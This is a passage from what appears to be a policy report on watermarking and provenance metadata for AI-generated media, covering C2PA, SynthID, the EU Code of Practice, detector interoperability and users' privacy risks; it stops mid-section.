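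OpenAI kept some independence, since its version of the mark identifies a picture as OpenAI's and the company runs its own checking tool. The announcement does not give the terms of the partnership, such as whether OpenAI pays, who holds the keys and what happens if the partnership breaks down. OpenAI could put a different watermark on new pictures, but the old ones would still carry SynthID, and someone would have to keep running a detector for them. This differs greatly from C2PA, where a company's patent promises outlast its membership.

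Google also decides how SynthID for images changes and who may use it. Outsiders have had too little access to measure how well it works. A single owner can repair a broken watermark much faster than a committee can, but if someone finds a reliable way to remove or forge SynthID, the marks of all four companies may fail at once.

Google's lead has not carried over to text. Although Google had described a text version of SynthID two years earlier, OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October. Mistral also built its own.

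### Where companies met lawmakers

In August 2024 OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft backed AB 3211, a California bill that would have required AI companies to put provenance data in their output and large platforms to display it. A trade group that represented Adobe and Microsoft had called an earlier version unworkable, and the companies gave their support after it was amended. The Assembly passed the bill without opposition, but the session ended before the full Senate voted. Buffy Wicks, who wrote the bill, introduced AB 853 the next year, and it became law.

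All three companies had seats on C2PA's Steering Committee and already used Content Credentials. The bill would have cost them less than competitors starting from nothing, and much of the new work would have fallen on platforms. The bill could still have been good, since a legal duty is an obvious way to stop platforms from stripping provenance data. But lawmakers should treat such support as evidence that the rule suits the companies' existing products, and ask separately whether it suits other companies' products.

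C2PA has also approached policymakers directly. In March 2026 it presented an event on Capitol Hill with ITIF, a Washington think tank. It also took part in an international survey of authenticity standards intended to inform regulators. The survey appears in the Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*.

Companies could comment on the EU Code through working groups, and OpenAI says it contributed alongside hundreds of others. OpenAI announced its support the day after publication and asked that the Code remain flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques. Three weeks earlier, it had adopted the combination the Code requires, signed metadata and a watermark. It is hard to tell who influenced whom, because the March draft had already proposed this combination and many researchers also recommended it.

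By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, up from about 190 at the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The total is a loose measure of commitment, partly because 14 of the deployers are local offices of two advertising networks, McCann and Universal Media. The providers' section is open to companies that sell marking tools, and its signatories include Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona.

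Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed as providers. These six matter far more than the total number of signatories, because their systems produce so much of the content the Code covers. The other seven members of C2PA's Steering Committee are not on the list, including Adobe, Amazon and TikTok, which offer generative tools. Apple, Midjourney, ElevenLabs, Runway and xAI are also absent, as are Nvidia and Kakao, which use SynthID.

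A company that hasn't signed the Code may still comply with the law, and Adobe in particular already digitally signs its AI output. But companies that don't sign the Code give up some influence. The Commission planned two task forces for September 2026, in which signatories would share good practice, comment on how the measures were working and help to improve the techniques. Because the Code leaves common benchmarks to the AI Office, companies in the task forces will have the best chance to tell the Office which tests they consider fair.

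### Does the EU Code favour C2PA?

The Code states that interoperability standards exist only for signed metadata, which looks like a neutral way of choosing C2PA without naming a product.

The statement was nearly right about which standards were finished in June 2026. Watermarks had no finished standard, but one was being developed. JPEG (2026), the committee responsible for the image format, had advanced a watermarking part of its JPEG Trust framework to committee draft in March. Britain's standards body published a draft for comment on 14 July, five weeks after the Code appeared (BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 21617-3 Information technology* (2026)). Fingerprints already had an international standard, ISCC, although a shared way of computing them doesn't help much if companies keep separate registries.

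The statement also does not single out C2PA. ISO and IEC published the core of JPEG Trust in January 2025, according to the Serbian standards body's catalogue entry (ISS, *ISO/IEC 21617-1:2025*, 2025). By formal status, JPEG Trust has the better claim to be an established standard. C2PA has the advantage in practice because its members had spent five years building it into cameras, editing programs and AI generators. A company that has to comply quickly will choose the format that its suppliers and customers can already read.

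The Code does favour C2PA, but mostly by describing a situation that early adopters had created. The formats were not equally ready, and the drafters could hardly have said otherwise. But they could have mentioned the watermarking draft and set a date to revisit the statement, so that companies knew the question was still open.

The effect on watermarks may be larger. Signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, and a standard still in draft in July 2026 is unlikely to be ready and widely used by then. Signatories could easily meet the deadline by adopting a watermark that other companies already use, and SynthID is the obvious candidate. The rule could therefore strengthen a technique that one company owns, even though it looks neutral between watermarks.

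### Archives and the military

Public bodies that were early users include the BBC and the US defence department, which has run a pilot with Content Credentials. The department could become as influential a first customer for signing software as the US Navy was for nuclear reactors.

Archives have unusual needs because they keep files for decades, while signing certificates expire, and they convert files to new formats, which breaks the hard binding. In July 2025 staff at the Library of Congress announced a discussion group for government bodies, libraries, archives and museums. One of its stated goals is to send feedback to C2PA so that the specification better serves digital preservation (Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). In April 2026 the group arranged a discussion with a co-chair of C2PA's work on text. But the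 Library is not on C2PA's membership list, so its influence depends on persuading members.

It may have more leverage as a customer that can choose another standard. In August 2026 FADGI, a group of US federal agencies that sets digitisation guidelines, published draft advice for such institutions, *TCR4CAP* (2026), with contributors from the Library and the Smithsonian. The draft presents Content Credentials and JPEG Trust as options. Institutions that don't need digital signatures or outside trust services could instead extend PREMIS, a metadata standard that archives already use, and the draft includes a table matching PREMIS concepts to C2PA's.

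The draft also separates AI-assisted, AI-modified and AI-generated material. Under its definitions, correcting a photograph's colours is assistance, filling in a damaged area is modification, and making a picture from a prompt is generation. The EU Code leaves a similar distinction optional.

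## How can one check read the marks of many companies?

A newsroom needs only one validator to check the signed metadata of an unfamiliar picture, because C2PA manifests share a common format. Watermarks have no common format, so each one usually needs a detector from the company that owns it, and a journalist can't tell from the picture which company to ask. IPTC, the press standards body, notes in its commentary on the EU Code that fact-checkers have to upload an image by hand to each AI provider's system. They can't check the metadata instead if a platform has already stripped it.

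### What 50 separate checks would cost

If 50 AI companies each had their own watermark and detector, checking one picture would take 50 queries. Deutsche Welle would have to send seven million queries a day to check its 140,000 daily agency images.

False alarms add up too. Suppose each detector wrongly reports a mark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures, and the detectors make their mistakes independently. The chance of at least one false alarm is then

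1 − 0.999<sup>50</sup> ≈ 4.9%

Even if none of Deutsche Welle's pictures carried a mark, about 6,800 of them would set off a detector every day. Fifty is a plausible number. The European Commission counted 103 signatories to the provider section of the Code in November, though many of them probably build on other companies' models and could share those companies' marks.

The true figure could be lower than 4.9% if the detectors tend to wrongly flag the same unusual images. It could also be much higher if even one detector is less accurate than the rest. If one of the 50 wrongly flagged 5.9% of unmarked images, as did the best TrustMark variant that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, the total would rise to 10.4%. OpenAI's text detector has a target false positive rate of 1%, and 50 detectors like it would flag about 40% of unmarked passages.

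Stricter thresholds would reduce false alarms, but detectors would miss more marked pictures. To bring the total false-alarm rate for pictures back down to 0.1%, each detector could wrongly flag only one unmarked picture in 50,000. If the scores of marked and unmarked pictures follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that previously found 95% of marked pictures would then find fewer than three quarters.

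### The tools that exist

Google's SynthID Detector comes closest to a single check. It already reads the marks of four companies, and Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Apple will join them. Google gave the tool to selected journalists and researchers in 2025 and opened it to everyone in October 2026. Users sign in and upload an image, video or sound file, and the tool shows whether it found a watermark (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). For video and sound, it also shows which segments carry the mark.

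The material that Rijo reviewed gives no error rates for the portal, though Google admits in its FAQ that the portal can, very rarely, report a mark that isn't there. Google DeepMind's researchers reported that a version of SynthID made for partners detected 99.72% of marked images under the most damaging edits they tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The portal can't check 140,000 pictures a day, because Google sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a "media signature" of the file for 24 hours.

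OpenAI's tool looks for the same watermark, SynthID, but reports only OpenAI's own marks. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, the tool checks images for C2PA manifests and SynthID, and audio for SynthID only. It does not detect images from other companies' generators, so journalists may have to try two tools even when two companies use the same watermarking technique.

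The tool gives a separate result for each kind of mark and no overall verdict. To count as "detected", a manifest must name OpenAI as the issuer, record that AI generated the image, and be either trusted or merely valid. Taken literally, this rule would let a forger get a positive result by putting OpenAI's name on a home-made certificate, although a separate field would show that the manifest was not trusted.

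OpenAI checks text only for organisations it has approved, such as academic institutions. Mistral has its own text watermark and must provide a detector for it because it signed the Code. The Code does not require either company to accept the other's approvals, so a fact-checker may have to apply to both.

Google's ban on bulk checking and OpenAI's strict rate limits conflict with the Code's promise of unlimited free checks for journalists and fact-checkers, unless the companies give these users another way to check. OpenAI lets organisations apply for higher limits, but decides case by case.

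### C2PA's directory

C2PA's list of watermarks and fingerprints that can lead to a lost manifest is the beginning of a common directory. Between mid-September and 4 November 2026, C2PA expanded the list from 53 entries to 57, of which 48 are watermarks. Each entry includes the method's name, the media it covers and a contact. But only nine include the address of a lookup service, and none of those nine is for SynthID or for OpenAI's or Mistral's text watermark.

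Being on the list does not show that a method is good. One of the "fingerprints", for example, is an ordinary SHA-256 hash, which no longer matches a picture after even the slightest change.

The list also shows that sharing a technique isn't enough for one check to read several companies' marks. Three companies have separately registered versions of Video Seal, an open watermark from Meta. Someone with Meta's decoder could probably read the bits in all three but would still need to know what each company's bits mean. ImmoStory, one of the three, makes property videos and solves this by putting the same public 64-bit number in every mark to identify it as ImmoStory's. AIDR Studio, which generates speech with a different open watermark, uses an 8-bit number for the same purpose. If a decoder returned random bits for unmarked clips, about one clip in 256 would seem to come from AIDR, but ImmoStory's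 number would almost never turn up by chance.

Once a tool has read a watermark, it can look up the manifest through C2PA's standard Soft Binding Resolution API. The tool sends the name of the watermarking method and the number it has read, gets back the identifiers of any matching manifests, and can then fetch any of those manifests. This lookup also filters out most false alarms. If a service has registered ten million of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit numbers, a random number read from an unmarked picture will match one of them only about 0.2% of the time.

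However, the interface finds only manifests, so the lookup returns nothing if a company has watermarked a picture without storing a manifest for it. A tool that sends only the number must also already know which watermark it is reading, and the newsroom doesn't know that. Uploading the whole file avoids this problem, but only if the newsroom has picked a service that supports the right watermark.

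### Sending the query to everyone

Measure 3.4 of the EU Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors interoperable. Bontcheva and colleagues let them choose one or more of four routes:

- a standard access method, which lets software pass a query to the relevant detectors and interpret their answers;
- a public "signpost" in the content that names the right detector;
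- a shared detector run by a consortium of signatories;
- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability.

A standard access method would let the journalist upload a picture once instead of 50 times. But if the software has no information about the picture's origin, it still has to query all 50 companies' detectors, and the chance of a false alarm stays at 4.9%.

Forwarding every check to every company could be expensive for small firms. Google says that people make a million SynthID checks a day, according to Rijo. At that volume, a start-up whose users had made a few thousand pictures would have to run a million checks a day, nearly all of them on other companies' pictures. Under the Code, signatories should avoid this traffic where they can read a signpost instead. A small firm could also publish its detector as software for others to run, but attackers could then study it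 for as long as they liked.

Whoever runs the routing service gains some power, since they choose which companies to ask and how to word the answers. They could also hide the newsroom's identity from the companies, but the companies would then find it harder to spot an attacker sending thousands of near-identical pictures.

The picture itself is harder to protect. An unpublished photograph might go to 50 companies, including one the story is about. The Code requires companies to delete uploads straight after the check. It also encourages them, where feasible, to ask only for data that is derived from the picture and doesn't reveal what it shows.

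Routing can also fail without the user noticing. If each of the 50 services is up 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 50 will respond only about 60% of the time. A journalist who sees "no watermark found" needs to know how many companies' services didn't respond.

### A signpost in the picture

A signpost is a mark that anyone can read, and it identifies which detector to use. It can be a second invisible watermark, and it can be small, since six bits are enough to number 50 companies. Software on the newsroom's own computer reads the signpost and then queries only the company it identifies.

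This nearly eliminates false alarms, because both tools have to be wrong about the same picture. Even if the signpost reader wrongly flagged 15.3% of unmarked pictures, as the worst TrustMark variant did, and the company's detector wrongly flagged 0.1%, both would flag only about 0.015% of unmarked pictures.

Signposts give nobody much power. Somebody has to assign the company numbers and keep the directory of detectors, but a public body could do that. A small firm has to add the extra mark to everything it generates, but in return most of the queries it gets are about its own pictures.

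Anyone can read the signpost to see which company's tool made a picture. That's harmless in most cases, but more sensitive if the signpost also contains a unique number, because anyone could then tell that posts from two apparently unconnected accounts came from the same original file.

However, people can remove a signpost or replace it with another company's. If they replace it, the newsroom's software queries the wrong company, which truthfully answers that it found nothing. The software could query all 50 companies whenever it finds no signpost, but genuine photographs have no signpost either, so doing this routinely would bring back nearly all the queries and false alarms that signposts were supposed to prevent. It makes more sense to save the full search for important pictures, such as the only photograph of a president's arrest.

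### A shared detector

With a shared detector, the journalist visits one site and the member companies do the remaining work. The Code requires that any signatory, however small, be able to join the consortium, and that the detector work with those outside it. It also requires safeguards for members' confidential technical information.

The number of false alarms depends on how many tests the site runs. One test is enough if all the members use the same watermark, but if they keep 50 different ones, the site has to run 50 tests, and the journalist may not realise it. The table compares these arrangements for one unmarked picture, using the same error rates as before.

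| Arrangement | Queries the journalist sends | Company detectors run | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate detectors | 50 | 50 | 4.9% |
| Standard access method without signposts | 1 | 50 | 4.9% |
| Signposts, with no search if none is found | At most 1 | 0.15 on average | 0.015% |
| Shared detector for 50 watermarks | 1 | 50 | 4.9% |
| Shared detector for one common watermark | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |

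A common watermark looks attractive in this table, but it gives the company that owns it a lot of control. Google's portal shows how this might work, since it can read four companies' marks only because all four use SynthID. To count as the consortium the Code describes, the portal would have to be open to other signatories on fair terms. A good test would be whether a company could join and keep using a different watermark.

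A shared detector is probably the cheapest option for a small firm, which could split the running costs with others and perhaps get a ready-made watermark. But the firm might have to entrust its detection keys to a body dominated by larger competitors. Whoever runs the detector could also see which pictures newsrooms were investigating. If the detector held every member's keys, one theft could expose all of their watermarks. The detector would also report nothing for pictures from companies outside the consortium, and a hurried user could take that as a sign that the pictures were genuine.

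The option of a "comparable" solution allows for better ideas. It mainly suits large companies, which can afford to develop something new and argue for it before a regulator. The Code doesn't say how to measure whether a solution is comparable, so a company could use this option to defend a system that suits its own products but works poorly with other companies' systems.

### Why open detectors help attackers

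All of these routes make detectors easier to reach, which also helps people who want to defeat them. If a light, random edit erases a watermark 1% of the time, an attacker who can query the detector could test 300 edited copies and have a 95% chance of finding one without the watermark. A limit of ten checks a day would make this take a month, or less for someone with several accounts. Forgers can use the same method in reverse, adjusting a real photograph until the detector reports a mark.

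Companies therefore restrict access. OpenAI forbids users from querying its tool repeatedly to work out how to remove a watermark. In 2025 Google announced a partnership with one outside verification firm, GetReal Security, to detect SynthID, according to Google's *SynthID Detector*. Such limits slow down attackers, but also newsrooms with thousands of pictures to check.

A signpost can't have these protections because anyone must be able to read it. The Code's first draft, in December 2025, asked for comments on "shared aggregated verifier(s)". Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) then made a second, publicly readable watermark compulsory in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. This watermark had to name the detector's provider and carry an identifier for the file's metadata. The drafters admitted that such a mark "cannot provide security guarantees"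 and exempted it from the requirement to resist deliberate attacks.

Under the second draft, signatories would also have helped the Commission build a shared repository of public watermarks and detector addresses. If the Commission found it feasible, a common detection interface that people could run on their own computers would have followed. The final Code replaced this plan with the choice of four routes.

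The provider section of the final Code does not give a reason for the change, but two of its requirements may help explain it. Whichever route a company takes, it must not weaken other watermarks in the content, and it must include safeguards against misuse. A compulsory second watermark could conflict with both requirements, because two signals in the same pixels can interfere and a public one is easy to copy. It would also have added a cost for every provider. By the time the final text appeared in June, OpenAI had adopted SynthID, so two of the largest companies could share a detector without a signpost.

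The security objection is weaker than it sounds, because a signpost only shows people which company to ask, and the secure watermark still provides the evidence. If someone removes the signpost, the newsroom has to try 50 companies, as it does today. A better objection is that the signpost might damage the secure watermark, but engineers can measure that damage, and the drafters could have required the signpost only from companies whose marks passed such a test.

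Signposts and a standard access method would work well together, since software could read the company's number and send one query in a format every detector accepts. The Code allows this combination but doesn't require it. The Commission's list of signatories, last updated on 18 November, doesn't show which route each company has chosen. If some build a shared detector while others add signposts, all could meet the February deadline, but a journalist would still have to check several places.

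## Why do producers mark their media, or decline to?

Even a perfect detector can only find marks that producers have added. Some producers add them because their customers want proof of origin or because the law requires it. Others decline because their customers would rather not reveal that they used AI.

### Image generators before the EU duty

In 2025 most image generators left their pictures unmarked. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used systems. Ten belonged to companies that ran their own models, and ten were on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The other 30 came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The researchers made at least two pictures with each system, one of "A PhD student" and one obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They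 looked for metadata in the files, ran publicly available watermark detectors, and read each system's documentation and any published code.

The researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of these marked only some of their pictures. Eight of the ten companies with their own models added marks, compared with 11 of the other 40 systems. The most common method was metadata, which is easy to remove. The researchers found no system that combined C2PA's signed metadata with an invisible watermark, a combination that is now the usual way to meet the EU Code. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because some watermarks have no public detector and some pictures may have lost their metadata during download.

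Only nine systems (18%) put a visible label on the deepfake, and five of those let users remove it, in some cases by paying for a subscription. The companies that charge for removal evidently expect some customers to pay for pictures without a label, so the label is useful to them mainly because they can charge to remove it.

Large companies have more to gain from marking. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that many of them run search engines or social platforms and don't want these filled with AI pictures that can't be identified. They also need to keep such pictures out of the data for their next models, since training on AI output can make a model worse. Developers of small apps have neither concern. They often rent their model from a larger company, and the study found that the marks in the larger company's own product often didn't carry over to these apps.

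Producers that mark their media do not always sign the EU Code. Midjourney, Runway and xAI all marked their pictures in the study, but none was on the Commission's list of signatories in November 2026. The researchers published their testing software, so a regulator could repeat the count with little effort now that the duty to mark applies.

### One rule, three policies for text

For text, AI companies responded differently to the same EU duty. Google was already watermarking most of its AI-generated text by August 2026, according to Information Age. Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral then each chose a different policy.

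Anthropic chose the broadest scope, marking text from its Claude models worldwide, in its own apps, through its programming interface (API) and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It has also extended the mark to older models, but warns that on six of them the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. The technique is a version of Google's published SynthID method for text, so Google's lead in image watermarks carried over to text in this case. But Anthropic uses its own secret key, so a detector for Google's text can't detect Claude's mark.

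*How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company marks text globally because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". Raschka, an AI researcher, found this puzzling, because software adds the mark while the model is writing and could presumably do so only for Europeans. Someone replied that the AI Act covers Anthropic because it offers Claude on the EU market. That explains why Anthropic has to mark some text, but not why it marks a letter from someone in Ohio to a neighbour. A better explanation may be that Anthropic often can't tell where its text will end up. An American company might use Claude to answer customers in France, for example.

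Anthropic also marks some text that the law leaves out. The Commission's guidelines exclude translations, but Anthropic marks them because Claude chooses every word. The law also exempts tools that only help with standard editing. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that companies may still mark edited text, and considers it reasonable at scale not to distinguish text that Claude wrote from text it helped with.

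In October, OpenAI chose a narrower policy and began adding its watermark by default to text that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex write for eligible users in the EU, but not elsewhere. Developers anywhere can turn the mark on for some models in the API, where it is off by default. OpenAI said that starting in one region gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as Rijo reports, and that developers could decide how the mark fitted their own legal duties. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that OpenAI hasn't said whether the mark will become the default worldwide.

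OpenAI is less hesitant about pictures, and marks supported images even when developers make them through the API.

Mistral's policy, announced in December, falls between the other two. Williams (2026), in *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*, reports that marking is on by default in Mistral's Vibe app, even when the app runs another company's model. It is off by default in the API and in Studio, Mistral's developer platform, but developers can turn it on for a single request or a whole organisation.

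| Company | Text from its own apps | Text from its API | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Marked worldwide | Marked worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | Marked in the EU | Marked if the developer asks | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
| Mistral | Marked | Marked if the developer asks | Anyone |

These defaults greatly affect how much text is marked. Suppose each company produces half its text through its apps and half through its API, that 15% of the app text is for people in the EU, and that developers turn marking on for a tenth of the API text. Anthropic would then mark nearly all its text, Mistral 55% and OpenAI 12.5%. If the API's share were 80%, Mistral's figure would fall to 28% and OpenAI's to 11%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how much coverage depends on developers, most of whom will probably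 keep the default.

OpenAI's regional limit also means that some ChatGPT text read in Europe is unmarked. For example, an article that an American writes with ChatGPT and publishes on a French website will normally carry no mark, even though its readers are in the EU.

As Rijsbosch and colleagues read the AI Act, a company that builds an app on another company's model is normally the app's provider, so it has the duty to mark the output. But a small developer may not know about this duty. The researchers suggest treating companies that offer ready-to-use APIs as providers too. Regulators would then have far fewer companies to check, and those companies are better able to build a good watermark.

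A company that marks its output more widely than its competitors also risks losing customers who dislike marks. Anthropic tried to reassure its users that watermarking wouldn't be specific to Claude, because other major developers had signed the same Code, but this turned out to be only partly true outside Europe. Since October, Americans who want unmarked text have had a reason to prefer ChatGPT. A law can remove this disadvantage only where it applies, and only if companies can't avoid it through a default setting.

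### Why Claude's users objected

As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*, Anthropic was one of the first large AI developers to explain in practical terms how it would comply. It therefore received much of the early criticism. The News International's *Claude’s invisible watermarks on AI-generated text spark users backlash* (2026) described unhappy users on 11 August. A TechRadar headline quoted a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers", and Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) reported a "noticeable wave" of cancelled subscriptions. It is unclear how many people left, and online complaints are a poor guide to the number.

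Some critics thought the mark would make Claude's writing worse. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool should always choose the best word it can. Gruber accepted that speed and cost limit quality, because users benefit from fast, cheap answers, but argued that users gain nothing from a hidden mark.

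Anthropic replies that when several words would do, Claude already chooses between them with a random number, and that the watermark only changes where that number comes from. The company compares this to a board game in which players use the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are just as random, but someone who knows the digits can later recognise the game. Anthropic also cites Google's experiment with SynthID, in which users rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

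The evidence favours Anthropic on quality. Gruber's comparison of the watermark to a crooked coin that favours certain words fits the green-list scheme better than SynthID. But he was right to complain that Anthropic, in its first announcement, promised a harmless mark without explaining how it worked. Anthropic published an explanation on 14 August, after the criticism had begun.

A more serious objection is that the mark can make human work look like AI work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who write their own announcements and use Claude only to tidy or translate them. In Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), Mike Masnick worries about disabled people and those who write in a second language. A result that shows only that someone used AI puts these writers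 in the same category as people who use it to deceive.

Anthropic says the watermark can only attach to words that Claude chooses. If Claude only corrects the commas, it may choose too few words for a detector to notice the mark. This reassures someone who wants a light proofread, but not someone who writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it into English. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the mark will be strong even though all the ideas are the writer's. Since the law doesn't require marks on translations, Anthropic could reduce the problem by leaving them unmarked where it can identify them.

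Users may also worry that others could use the mark against them. The US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material, and the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that a watermark could become evidence in a dispute over how much of a work AI wrote. It would be weak evidence because, according to Anthropic, the mark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

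### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models for anyone to run, which leaves them little control over whether users mark the output. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, whose image models many apps use, have published code that includes an invisible watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues found this watermark in some apps that hadn't mentioned it, but not in many others that used the same companies' models. Of the ten systems they tested on Hugging Face, only two marked any pictures.

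Text is even harder to mark. Google's and OpenAI's methods add the mark when software picks the next word. The mark isn't part of the model, so someone who downloads a language model can avoid it by using software that doesn't add it. A developer can instead build a structural mark into the model, but Puccetti rated structural marks lower than ordinary watermarks.

Customers who run Mistral's software on their own computers have to create their own secret watermarking keys and sign files with their own certificate. They also have to store old keys if they want to recognise their earlier output. Mistral's public checker presumably can't find marks made with keys it doesn't have, so a newsroom checking a file would need to know which customer to ask.

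The marking duty in Article 50 of the AI Act applies to finished systems, including open-source ones, but not to the models inside them. A company that puts a downloaded model into an app must therefore mark the app's output. If someone runs the model at home, the law may not require anyone to mark the output, because the model's developer hasn't supplied a finished system and a private user has no marking duty.

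The EU Code does little to close this gap, since it only encourages signatories to build marking into the models they supply. Leaving this optional spares developers from having to add marks that skilled users can remove. But Rijsbosch and colleagues argue that a built-in mark would still be worthwhile, because media would be marked by default unless someone acted to remove the mark. Most of the apps in their study that named an outside model used one from a handful of developers, so persuading even two or three of those developers to build in marking could have a large effect on ordinary use. It would do less to stop deliberate forgers, who could keep using older unmarked models.

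### Cameras, and Nikon's mistake

Camera makers mark pictures because their customers want to prove that a picture is real. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials, the M11-P, in October 2023, and Sony and Nikon later offered signing on some professional models. Google's Pixel 10 brought Content Credentials to an ordinary phone. Until California's rule for new devices starts in 2028, camera makers have to judge whether enough buyers want the feature.

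Signing also carries a risk for the maker, as Nikon found. It added signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, and within weeks Adam Horshack used a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode to make the camera sign an AI-generated image. That mode combines a new shot with a picture already on the memory card, and the camera signed the result even if the older picture had come from elsewhere. Horshack didn't have to break the encryption or steal a key. Nikon suspended its signing service in September and later revoked the certificate.

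Revocation applies to genuine photographs as well as fakes, so photographers who had used Nikon's signing feature properly lost their proof wherever a validator checked for revocation. A time-stamp can show that a signature is older than the revocation, but that doesn't help much, because the flaw had been there since Nikon introduced the feature and even the earliest signatures are open to doubt.

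A camera maker can reduce the risk of signing an older picture as a fresh photograph by testing every feature that brings older pictures into a new file, and by refusing to sign the result as new. But each new feature needs the same check, so signing is a continuing expense, and most buyers can't yet see the benefit.

Makers of editing software can pass more of the benefit on to customers who have to comply with the law. Since August 2026, Adobe's tools for large companies have automatically added C2PA metadata to AI-generated and AI-edited content. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* says customers can't turn this off, although visible watermarks remain optional. Customers may accept the metadata more readily than Claude's users accepted a watermark, because it doesn't alter the picture and is easy to remove afterwards.

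### How a newsroom would sign

A newsroom could preserve the camera's signature until publication, but every program that handles the picture would have to support C2PA. Publishing software often shrinks and compresses pictures for different screens, and each new version needs a new hard binding. Williams therefore suggests adding the manifest at publication. This is simpler, but if earlier programs have discarded the camera's record, readers learn only that the newsroom published the picture.

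The newsroom also needs a certificate, a safe place for its private key and rules about who may use the key. Certificate authorities set their own prices, but staff time may cost more than the certificate. As with small camera makers, much of the cost is the same however many pictures the newsroom signs. A local paper might therefore be better off having a shared service sign for it, although it would then depend on that service to protect the key.

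Photographers and newsrooms sign their media for several reasons. Kaye and Dixon describe people who use C2PA to support the authenticity of pictures from elections and war zones, to claim credit for their work, or to state whether AI companies may train on it. Some producers want their names on everything they make, but being named could put others in danger.

### The film-maker who never used AI

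WITNESS, the human rights group, illustrates the danger with an imagined case, which Techdirt quotes. A documentary film-maker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. When she installs it, she enters her name, email address and country. By default, the software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced menu she has never opened.

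Late in production, she films managers confronting workers who are organising without official recognition. She decides to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation abroad and exports it as usual. The file contains her name, so anyone who gets hold of it can find out who filmed the confrontation.

The film-maker hasn't used AI, so a law about AI-generated content wouldn't require her to mark the clip. Her distributors made her use the software, and its maker chose the risky default. Marking laws could still make such cases more common by encouraging more companies to adopt C2PA. WITNESS also fears that a government could require journalists to register their identities before their work could carry verified credentials. This would require no changes to the specification, which already allows identity statements for legitimate purposes.

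WITNESS supports AI transparency rules and took part in the work on the EU Code, so this warning comes from a group that wants provenance standards to succeed. C2PA has also acknowledged the danger. In its own study of possible harms, quoted by Kaye and Dixon, it wrote that C2PA-enabled tools "may result in human rights violations" and that governments might misuse them.

C2PA lets people redact some details, such as where they filmed, but this helps only if the film-maker knows the details are there. Kaye and Dixon add that some kinds of data can't be redacted, and C2PA's study warns that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases. The film-maker could delete the whole manifest, but if her software has also added a watermark and stored a copy of the manifest online, the system that helps newspapers recover lost records could also restore her name.

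Another reply is that creators don't have to identify themselves. C2PA moved statements about people's identities out of its core specification and into a separate extension, and its guidance calls for including them only if the creator opts in. But Kaye and Dixon warn that companies' products may override this guidance, as happens in WITNESS's case. A better design would leave identity off by default and ask at each export whether to include it. A regulator could require this without knowing much about cryptography.

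The marks that EU law requires on AI output don't need to identify anyone, since the Code's compulsory metadata covers only the use of AI. Anthropic says neither its watermark nor its file metadata identifies the user, and OpenAI's text detector reports only whether it found the company's mark. California's rules are riskier for users' privacy because they require marks to include a time and a unique identifier, which a company could match to an account in its own records.

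The press freedom organisation could also protect the film-maker by checking the footage, removing her manifest and signing the published version itself. Viewers would have to trust the organisation's judgement, as readers trust a newspaper's when it quotes an anonymous source. But her name would still be in the original file, so she would need a safe way to send it.

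## What do platforms and publishers do with the marks?

Most people see pictures on a social platform or a news site, so a mark reaches them only if the company running it keeps the mark or tells them about it. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that companies often did neither.

### From upload to screen

Suppose the newspaper in the earlier example posts its signed photograph of a flooded street on a social platform. The platform's software decodes the file into pixels, shrinks the picture to several sizes, compresses each version and saves it as a new file. Each new file contains only what the software copies into it, and much software copies only the pixels. The platform's app later shows each viewer a version that suits their screen.

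Re-encoding usually removes the manifest, but the platform can still label the post if its software read the manifest first and saved the result. Viewers would then see a label but couldn't check the signature themselves. A platform can also read the manifest and show nothing. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Young and colleagues want platforms to show validated manifests by default and let users download them in full.

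Platforms discard metadata for three main reasons:

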